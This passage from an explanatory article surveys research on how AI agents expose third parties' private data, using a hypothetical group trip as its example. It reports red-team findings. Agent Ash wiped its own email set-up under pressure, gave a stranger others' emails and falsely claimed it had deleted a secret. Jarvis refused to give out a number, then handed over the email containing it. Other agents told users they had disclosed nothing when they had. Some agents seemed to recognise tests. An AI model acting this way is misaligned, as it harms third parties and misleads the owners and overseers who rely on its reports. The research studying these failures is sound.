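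A single slip in more than 200 messages is enough to count toward these figures, so they are not rates per message. For GPT-5, the share was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the model wrote every message five times. The formula for cousins in a DNA database also describes this build-up. If a fact has a 1% chance of appearing in any one unsuitable message, it has a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 40. An agent that keeps a note about Karim's debt for years is therefore much more likely to leak it at some point than on any single errand.

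*CIMemories* treats its facts as the user's own, and the three roles judged only what the user would want to share. In one message, a model gave an employer's benefits office the case number of the user's divorce. The user's spouse was also a party to the divorce, but the spouse's wishes don't affect the score. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) mentions another profile that includes the user's girlfriend. It also warns that many labels are missing from the published data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

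### Reading more than the errand requires

Ruth's agent went through two years of private messages to set a budget. Karim could object to that even if the agent had never written to the owner of the house. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of excess in *PrivacyPeek*. For each of 1,182 cases, they worked out the least information an agent needed, confirmed that it could finish the task with only that, and checked what it actually retrieved. In one example, an agent that needs a single vital sign also collects the patient's national ID number and home address.

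All ten agents collected too much information in some cases. The rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-5.1 at 21% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48%. Agents that completed more tasks tended to collect more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate and a fairly moderate rate of excess collection, so an agent can complete many tasks without a high rate of excess.

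Zhang and colleagues write mostly about the user's privacy, but many of their examples involve patients, staff and other people whose records the user handles. In those examples, the test measures what a third party would want to know. It also covers information that would support an inference. For example, an agent might retrieve an itemised list of purchases it doesn't need, from which it could conclude that someone is pregnant. Ruth's agent had the same kind of evidence in Nadia's calendar and messages.

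The government AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore found similar problems with office work in a joint evaluation, reported by Baek, Noh and colleagues in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Three agents carried out 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding new employees, paying refunds and booking flights. Much of the information concerned employees and customers. Another model played the user, giving short answers and leaving out details, as real users do.

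The two institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether any email contained a password-like key. An agent that never sent the email got no credit for that criterion. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks, and agents often finished a task while opening records they didn't need or sending information to the wrong people. Twelve tasks are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the institutes built their test environments separately, so the problems are less likely to have come from one faulty set-up.

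Some agents also behaved as if they had noticed they were in a simulation. An agent that recognises a test might be more careful than it would be in a real mailbox, so even the good scores may overstate how careful agents are in practice. The employees and customers also had an advantage over Ruth's friends, because a company can give its agent a written policy on handling their data, while Ruth gave hers one sentence about a cheap weekend.

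### Have newer models improved?

Comparisons within one test suggest some progress. In *PrivacyPeek*, GPT-5.1 collected too much information less often than GPT-4.1 (21% against 28%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4. But in Goel and Gurevych's study, two recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were 84 percentage points apart, so the choice of model can matter more than its age.

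*PrivacyFlow* (October 2026) reported that six models consistently failed to protect users' privacy in its own test, while scoring between 0.85 and 0.97 out of 1 for usefulness. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are behind the best models available at the end of 2026, and there appears to be no published test of how the newest models treat third parties.

*Agents That Know Too Much* found in June 2026 that no benchmark tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy. A model could therefore handle a calendar, old messages and the web well in separate tests and still reveal private information by combining what it finds in them.

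### Two weeks with live agents

Most of these tests end after one task, and in most of them only the user gives the agent instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let other people talk to six agents for two weeks. The agents had their own email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and wide control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The study looked for possible failures and didn't estimate how common they are.

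One researcher emailed a secret, a fictional password, to someone else's agent, Ash. Ash agreed to keep the secret but then revealed that it existed, and she asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email account. She approved this twice, and Ash wiped its own email set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall.

The reset did not even protect the secret, because the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The next day he asked Ash to post a summary of what it had done, and Ash posted one on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then accused Ash of stealing the researcher's password. The information in this case did belong to a third party, and Ash took her side against its owner, but it told more people that she had a secret. It could have advised her to change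 the password instead.

Ash was less protective of the people who had written to it. Another researcher, who wasn't its owner either, said he urgently needed some emails and asked for a list. Ash gave him the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine emails that other people had sent or received. Those correspondents are in Karim's position, since they wrote to one mailbox and a stranger read what they sent.

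A third agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number that appeared in an email. When asked for the email itself, Jarvis handed over the whole text, including the number and bank details. Most of the information belonged to Jarvis's fictional owner, but the same trick could work against a third party. An agent that refuses to discuss Karim's debts might still forward the conversation in which he mentions them.

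Users may not learn of such failures from the agent. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, and Baek and colleagues also saw agents make claims that didn't match their actions. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of what agents reveal through their behaviour in a web browser, found 4,663 sessions in which an agent leaked something about its user. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. If Ruth's agent told her it hadn't mentioned Ines's treatment to anyone, that would not be enough to reassure Ines.

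In the last failure that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents shared libel with one another. The agents could save what they received in memory files and use it in later conversations, so someone who wanted to correct a false claim about themselves would have to find every agent that had stored it and persuade each owner to have it removed.

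## Which designs would protect third parties, and what would they cost?

Developers can protect third parties at five points: when an agent collects information, draws a conclusion, stores something, sends a message or takes an action. Controls at the earlier points protect against more. If agents never store a false claim, nobody has to get it removed from their notes. If Karim's old message never reaches the agent, nobody can get it from the agent later, whereas a check on outgoing messages leaves a note about his debt on a company's computer. But an early control is more likely to block something useful, because it is applied before the agent knows much about the errand.

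### Hearing only the user

If Ruth wore camera glasses to dinner, her agent could try to ignore everyone except Ruth. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether audio models can do this. They made recordings in which a bystander talks in the background while a main speaker addresses the device, then asked the models multiple-choice questions about both people, always with "I don't know" as an option. In half of the runs, the model was supposed to answer every question. In the other half, the researchers told it to listen only to the main speaker, so the right answer to any question about the bystander was "I don't know."

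| Model | Main speaker, when told to ignore others | Bystander, when asked to answer | Bystander, when told to ignore others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama-Omni 2 | 33% | 15% | 87% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94% | 55% | 32% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, after training | 94% | 81% | 96% |

Llama-Omni 2 protected bystanders mainly by refusing to answer, even questions about the main speaker. The extra training by Zhan and colleagues, which used 3,768 recordings, worked much better. It paired each question with two instructions, one to answer it and one to refuse if it concerned the bystander.

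The same training also made the model much better at understanding bystanders when asked about them, so a company could use it to eavesdrop by leaving out the instruction. With the "I don't know" option removed, a second trained model, Qwen-2.5-Omni, still chose the right answer about the bystander 55% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was therefore still processing the bystander's speech and only declining to answer. Discarding the other voices before they reach the model would be safer, but a system that separated the voices first still answered about half of the bystander questions. The training also assumes a single main speaker, which a dinner conversation among five people rarely has.

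### Opening only what the errand needs

Ruth's agent didn't need two years of private messages to book a house. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when agents see less. They wrote 265 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or discharging a patient, and labelled every fact by whether the task required it and who was allowed to see it. In one set-up, a single agent saw everything. In another, each person had an agent that saw only that person's information and had to ask the other agents for the rest. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy.

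| Model | Set-up | Unneeded facts passed on at least once in three runs | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One agent sees everything | 40% | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One agent per person | 11% | 68% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent sees everything | 19% | 91% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | One agent per person | 12% | 69% | 42% |

Dividing the information protected people, but part of that protection came from the agents sharing less of everything. Every task could be solved without exposing anything private, so a better agent could have avoided the loss.

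Gupta and colleagues also measured which kinds of facts GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed when working as a single agent. It passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, 36% of private details attached to a fact it needed, and 43% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Ines's treatment is an attached detail, since the agent needed to know when she was free and found out why she was busy from the same calendar entry. Many calendars can already share free and busy times without the reasons. In the test, supplying a cleaned version of each fact together with a privacy warning substantially reduced violations, but someone had to know in advance what to remove.

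Setting these limits by hand for every errand would be tedious. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes one attempt to avoid this, and acknowledges that an agent's actions may not match what its user wants. Even a system that learned Ruth's preferences perfectly would have learned nothing about Karim's.

### Keeping scattered facts apart

A limit on inference would stop an agent from combining facts about a person to reach a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Suppose the odds that Ines is having chemotherapy are 1 to 99 before the agent opens her calendar. The clinic's name multiplies those odds by 20, and the three-week interval between appointments multiplies them by 15. Either clue alone leaves the probability below 17%, but together they raise it to about 75%.

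An agent could therefore have a rule against combining facts from different apps about anyone except its user. This rule would have helped Nadia, because the evidence of her pregnancy was split between her calendar and her messages, but not Ines, whose calendar contained both clues. It would also stop an agent from combining a friend's calendar with a text saying the calendar is out of date.

Nobody seems to have shown that such limits work. Chen and colleagues propose, as future work, access rules that account for possible inferences, while researchers have already built filters for voices and images. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests a different limit. The agent it describes infers its user's mood, habits and vulnerabilities to help them, but may not build such an intimate profile of other people, because the user cannot consent for them. It may still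 reason about other people as part of the situation around it. This would rule out a running file on Karim's finances, though perhaps not a single guess about what he can afford in March.

### Notes that expire

A safer note on Karim's finances would include the people it concerns, the message it came from and its expiry date. Karim could then ask to have every note about him deleted.

Even users have trouble getting agents to delete things. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests memory systems by putting the request in an ordinary message, as a user would. One system, A-MEM, can only overwrite a note. Requests to replace a fact succeeded almost everywhere in A-MEM, but facts users asked it to delete mostly survived. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data from connected apps separately.

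Deleting a message doesn't delete what the agent concluded from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording which messages each memory came from, so that a deletion request can remove the memory too. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) goes further by encrypting memories and destroying the keys to a message and everything derived from it. This also makes backups unreadable, even to the company. The method depends on the software tracking everything the agent read when it wrote a memory, so it can fail if a tool reads the memory without going through that software.

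The price of thorough deletion is that it also destroys memories that are only partly about Karim. If people ask the system to forget a share p of all messages, a memory based on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

Suppose Karim wrote 1% of the messages the agent has read. If he has them all erased, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but a long summary based on 300 has a 5% chance. Ruth would lose nearly all her agent's long summaries because one friend objected. *Forget the Lineage* therefore advises developers to write memories from a few messages at a time, which leaves the agent with a more fragmented picture of Ruth's life.

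Expiry requires no request from Karim. In *FSFM* (2026), the chance of retrieving a memory t days after its last use is e^(−λt), where λ sets how fast it fades. If the chance halves every 30 days, it is about 0.02% after a year. But each use resets t to zero, so if the agent consults a note on Karim's finances every 30 days, the chance of retrieving it would never fall below 50%. A memory that an agent is unlikely to retrieve may also still be stored, where a court or hacker could find it. A fixed deletion date would protect Karim better.

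These deletion systems act on the user's requests. None appears to have a tested way for someone like Karim to delete notes stored by another person's agent.

### Checking a message before it goes

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which makes an agent examine its own message before sending it. The agent lists each flow of information by Nissenbaum's five parameters, decides whether to allow it, and writes the message without the facts it decided to withhold. On PrivacyLens, this reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33% to 8%. In a harder version where OpenAI's o3 used three working tools, the leak rate fell from 29% to 17%.

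Microsoft's researchers report that the agent could still do its job with PrivacyChecker. Gupta and colleagues later found that it made the agent considerably less useful in their office tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, PrivacyChecker cut violations from 25% to 6%, but the share of needed facts the agent gathered fell from 97% to 78%. For Ruth, that could mean a message that keeps Ines's secret and leaves out the ferry time.

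Training could build the check into the model. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) describes a method that rewards a model for using appropriate information to finish a task and penalises it for disclosing inappropriate information. Training used only about 700 artificial examples. On PrivacyLens, it lowered the leak rate of Qwen2.5 14B from 53% to 34%, while helpfulness fell only from 2.37 to 2.30 on a three-point scale. Two of the other three models also improved, but Llama 3.1 8B did not.

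Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) object in *PrivacyAlign* that this reward only detects particular strings of text. A model could avoid the word "chemotherapy" but still hint at Ines's illness by writing that she will be too weak to travel. They instead trained models on the judgments of 599 people who compared pairs of messages and explained what each revealed. Some of the cases concerned a third party's information. Two people who judged the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked information, so even a model that learned these judgments perfectly would often contradict somebody's view. More human data is also not enough to make a small model reliable. When Gupta and colleagues tested a small model trained this way, it passed on 76% of the unneeded facts.

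A checker that learns only from Ruth's corrections would give her sole authority over other people's information, which *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) concludes users should not have. In that study, senders, recipients and the people a message was about disagreed on the limits of acceptable sharing. Recipients were less accepting of messages that fully identified people when an agent sent them.

### Does vaguer language help?

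An agent can also protect a secret by replacing it with something less precise. Wang and Jiang (2026) tested this in AgentSocialBench, a set of 352 scenarios where agents coordinate for people with secrets. They gave the agents templates for rewriting private facts, so that a diagnosis becomes "has some health considerations", treatment dates become "has regular appointments", and a debt becomes a "tight budget".

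The templates, combined with explicit privacy rules, prevented most of the worst leaks. With them, agents only hinted at or left out 77% to 93% of the facts they had stated outright without instructions. But agents also began to hint at 10% to 20% of the facts they had withheld. Wang and Jiang call this the abstraction paradox, in which having a polite phrase for a subject can lead an agent to bring it up. The overall leak rate fell only from 36% to 32% in two-party scenarios and rose slightly, from 11% to 13%, in group scenarios.

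According to Wang and Jiang, the judging model didn't have access to the agents' instructions and marked a phrase as a leak only if it made the secret guessable. It therefore penalised agents for some phrases that their instructions had approved, which seems right for the trip. Telling the group that Ines "has some health considerations" would start people wondering, and "tight budget" reveals most of what Karim wanted to hide. In Wang and Jiang's example of a woman in chemotherapy whose friends are planning a hike, the safest message is only that she prefers shorter, shaded trails. For Ruth's group, proposing the 20th would be enough.

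Most of the secrets in the test belonged to people who had their own agents and could write rules in advance. Ines could not, so an agent that protects her has to decide without rules from her when to say nothing.

### Approval before action

An agent could ask for approval before it does anything that affects a third party. Researchers have tested extra approvals for important actions, narrower permissions, and records of who authorised what. Chen and colleagues found no control that reliably stops an invalid approval from passing through a chain of agents and leading to a real booking or payment.

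The person who approves is usually the user. Ruth would probably have caught the sentence about chemotherapy if she had read it, because she knows Ines. But people who see too many prompts choose "always allow", as Matt Robb did before Muse gave out his address. An agent should therefore ask only before steps that would give someone new information about a third party or commit that person to something. It could look up ferry times without asking.

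Approval is also hard to take back. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several agents share a task and someone withdraws consent partway through, the withdrawal may not reach all of them. If the house owner's agent already has Joan's number when she decides not to come, Ruth's agent can delete its own copy but can only ask the other agent to do the same.

### What Fight for the Future demanded

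In 2026 an American digital rights group wrote an open letter to Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The letter, Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES*, uses almost the same example as Ruth's trip, a holiday rental that an agent books for a group of friends. Its demands would give other people in a conversation some control over the user's agent:

- Any participant could ban all agents from a private conversation, and private chats would start with the ban on.
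- Agents would need everyone's consent before sending chat data to a company's servers.
- An agent would have to declare itself in a chat and be as visible as a human participant.
- App developers could block agents in a way that users cannot override.
- Anyone subject to an agent could find out when it is working, what it reads, how long it keeps the data and why.

The letter also asks for on-device processing where possible, independent audits, and agents that use only the data a request requires. Lia Holland, the group's campaigns director, said in a press release that such products endanger "anyone who contacts the person who installs it." Fight for the Future (2026) had just published a working paper on the subject.

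Making agents declare themselves would be a very small burden. Borges's friends would have benefited if Liv had also explained what it kept. A ban that any participant can invoke is a greater burden. If one person in ten would object to an agent, Ruth would be unable to use hers in about a third of groups of five and in most groups of twenty. Banning agents by default would stop them in even more conversations, since most people don't change default settings. Ruth could still paste a message into her agent by hand, but she would be choosing that message herself.

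A block that users can't override would be hard on people who need an agent to read messages aloud or remember them. Letting them use an agent that runs only on their device and keeps nothing would be better. The letter also demands that data given to an agent be exempt from subpoena. A company can't promise that on its own, but it can avoid holding the data.

The letter says people should be able to change and delete whatever their own AI has collected about them. Karim needs the same power over Ruth's AI. The transparency demand would let him see what her agent reads, but no demand clearly lets him delete its notes about him.

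None of the six companies appears to have answered the letter publicly. Some have taken similar steps for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, kept personal memory out of ChatGPT's group chats. An industry consortium, MLCommons, published a draft list of 25 privacy risks from agents on October 1, 2026. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) says the aim is for agents to use only the data that the user's request requires. It also says that Google's data protection officer is one of two people profiled on the working group's page. The draft is not binding, and tests based on it are due in 2027.

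### How can an agent respect a stranger's refusal?

An agent has to know who someone is to leave out their information. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) describes a similar paradox for agents that manage their own users' privacy, which need extensive access to data in order to protect it. The problem is worse for third parties, because the people who most want to be left alone would have to give the agent a way to identify them.

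How much extra data this takes depends on the case. Karim's number is already in Ruth's contacts, so her agent needs only a "do not read" mark beside it. His brother is harder to protect because the old message may call him "my brother" or use a first name. To respect the brother's refusal, the agent would have to work out who Karim's relatives are. The agent has no number for a passer-by in front of Ruth's glasses, so it would need a template of their face or voice.

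A public register of refusals would make this worse. Suppose a million people register their faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The chance that it mistakes an unregistered passer-by for someone on the register is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The glasses would blank out most people on the street, and a company would hold face data on a million people who had asked not to be recorded.

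Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model recognise the main speaker and treat every other voice as off limits, so it needs no data about bystanders. More generally, an agent should keep a list of people who have consented and exclude everyone else by default. That protects Karim's brother without identifying him, but it also prevents the agent from using harmless information about people who wouldn't mind.

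Any recognition that remains would be safer on Ruth's own device. A mark beside Karim's number could stay on her phone, where no company could combine it with marks from his other friends. But models small enough for a phone may be worse at keeping information private, as Gupta and colleagues found with the small model they tested. On-device processing therefore works best with strict limits on what the agent may open, so that privacy depends less on the agent's judgment.

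Short retention conflicts with refusals in a different way. If the agent deletes everything after each trip, it also deletes the record that Karim said no, and it may read his message again when it plans the next trip. A permanent mark would prevent this but could itself be revealing. *Always-On Agents* points out that the pattern of deletions can leak information, and anyone who finds a mark saying "ignore Karim's finances" learns that there is something to ignore. If the agent keeps no notes on any third party's money or health, it needs no special mark for Karim, and short retention no longer conflicts with his refusal.

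### The weekend by the sea, planned again

Suppose Ruth makes the same request of an agent with these controls. The agent first asks her permission to open the last two weeks of the group chat and her friends' free and busy times. It doesn't open private messages. Once she approves, it introduces itself in the chat as Ruth's assistant, says that it will delete the replies after the trip, and invites anyone who would rather deal with Ruth to write to her.

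Each friend gets one short private form asking which weekends are impossible, the most they want to pay, and whether there is anything they don't eat. Nobody has to give reasons. The agent looks for a house below the lowest limit anyone gave and asks whether the whole group may pay in two parts. It doesn't announce that limit, because anyone who had named a higher figure would know that someone else was short of money. It proposes the 20th without saying why. Ruth sees the booking, the deposit and the details that will go to the owner on one screen, and approves them together.

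| Friend | What the friend gains | What Ruth loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | His date of birth goes only to the ferry company, and the agent deletes its copy after the trip | The agent has to ask him again next time |
| Ines | Neither the agent nor the group learns of her treatment | The agent can't avoid a bad weekend that Ines forgets to rule out |
| Karim | The agent never reads about the loan, and uses what he can afford now | She has to wait for his answer |
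| Joan | Her number and diet go to nobody until she accepts | A late answer may cost the group the house |

Ines also loses some protection. The old agent inferred that she would be tired and kept her weekend free without her having to ask. The new one sees only that she is busy on a Thursday, and would book the following Saturday if she said nothing. She may accept this to keep her illness private, but a friend who finds it hard to speak up might prefer the old agent if it had kept quiet in the chat.

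Ruth might find the delay most annoying. If each of the four friends has an 80% chance of replying on any given day, there is a 41% chance that all of them will have replied after one day and an 85% chance after two.

The number of interruptions depends mostly on what the agent asks about. On the first trip, it read, stored or passed on the friends' information in about 13 separate ways, three each for Tom, Ines and Karim and four for Joan. Suppose everyone has a mailbox with messages from 500 people and an agent that runs 300 errands a year, 30 of them involving four friends.

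| What the agent asks | Requests for this trip | Requests each person receives in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the mailbox, before each errand | 500 | 150,000 |
| Each friend, about each use | 13 | 390 |
| Each friend, once, on a single form | 4 | 120 |

The first rule would produce about 411 requests a day, more than anyone could read. The last would produce between two and three forms a week, replacing questions that friends planning a trip would mostly have asked each other anyway. Ruth would have to give two approvals.

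Researchers have tested several of these controls separately, but not the whole design. Chen and colleagues found no system shown to turn several people's preferences into a group plan that is both workable and fair. In GroupTravelBench, a test of such planning, agents missed some travellers' preferences and broke the group's constraints. Forms might help agents miss fewer preferences, though an agent can still misread a form.

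Nobody sends Karim's brother or Ines's children a form, but they are still better off than before because the agent never opens the message or the calendar entries that mention them.
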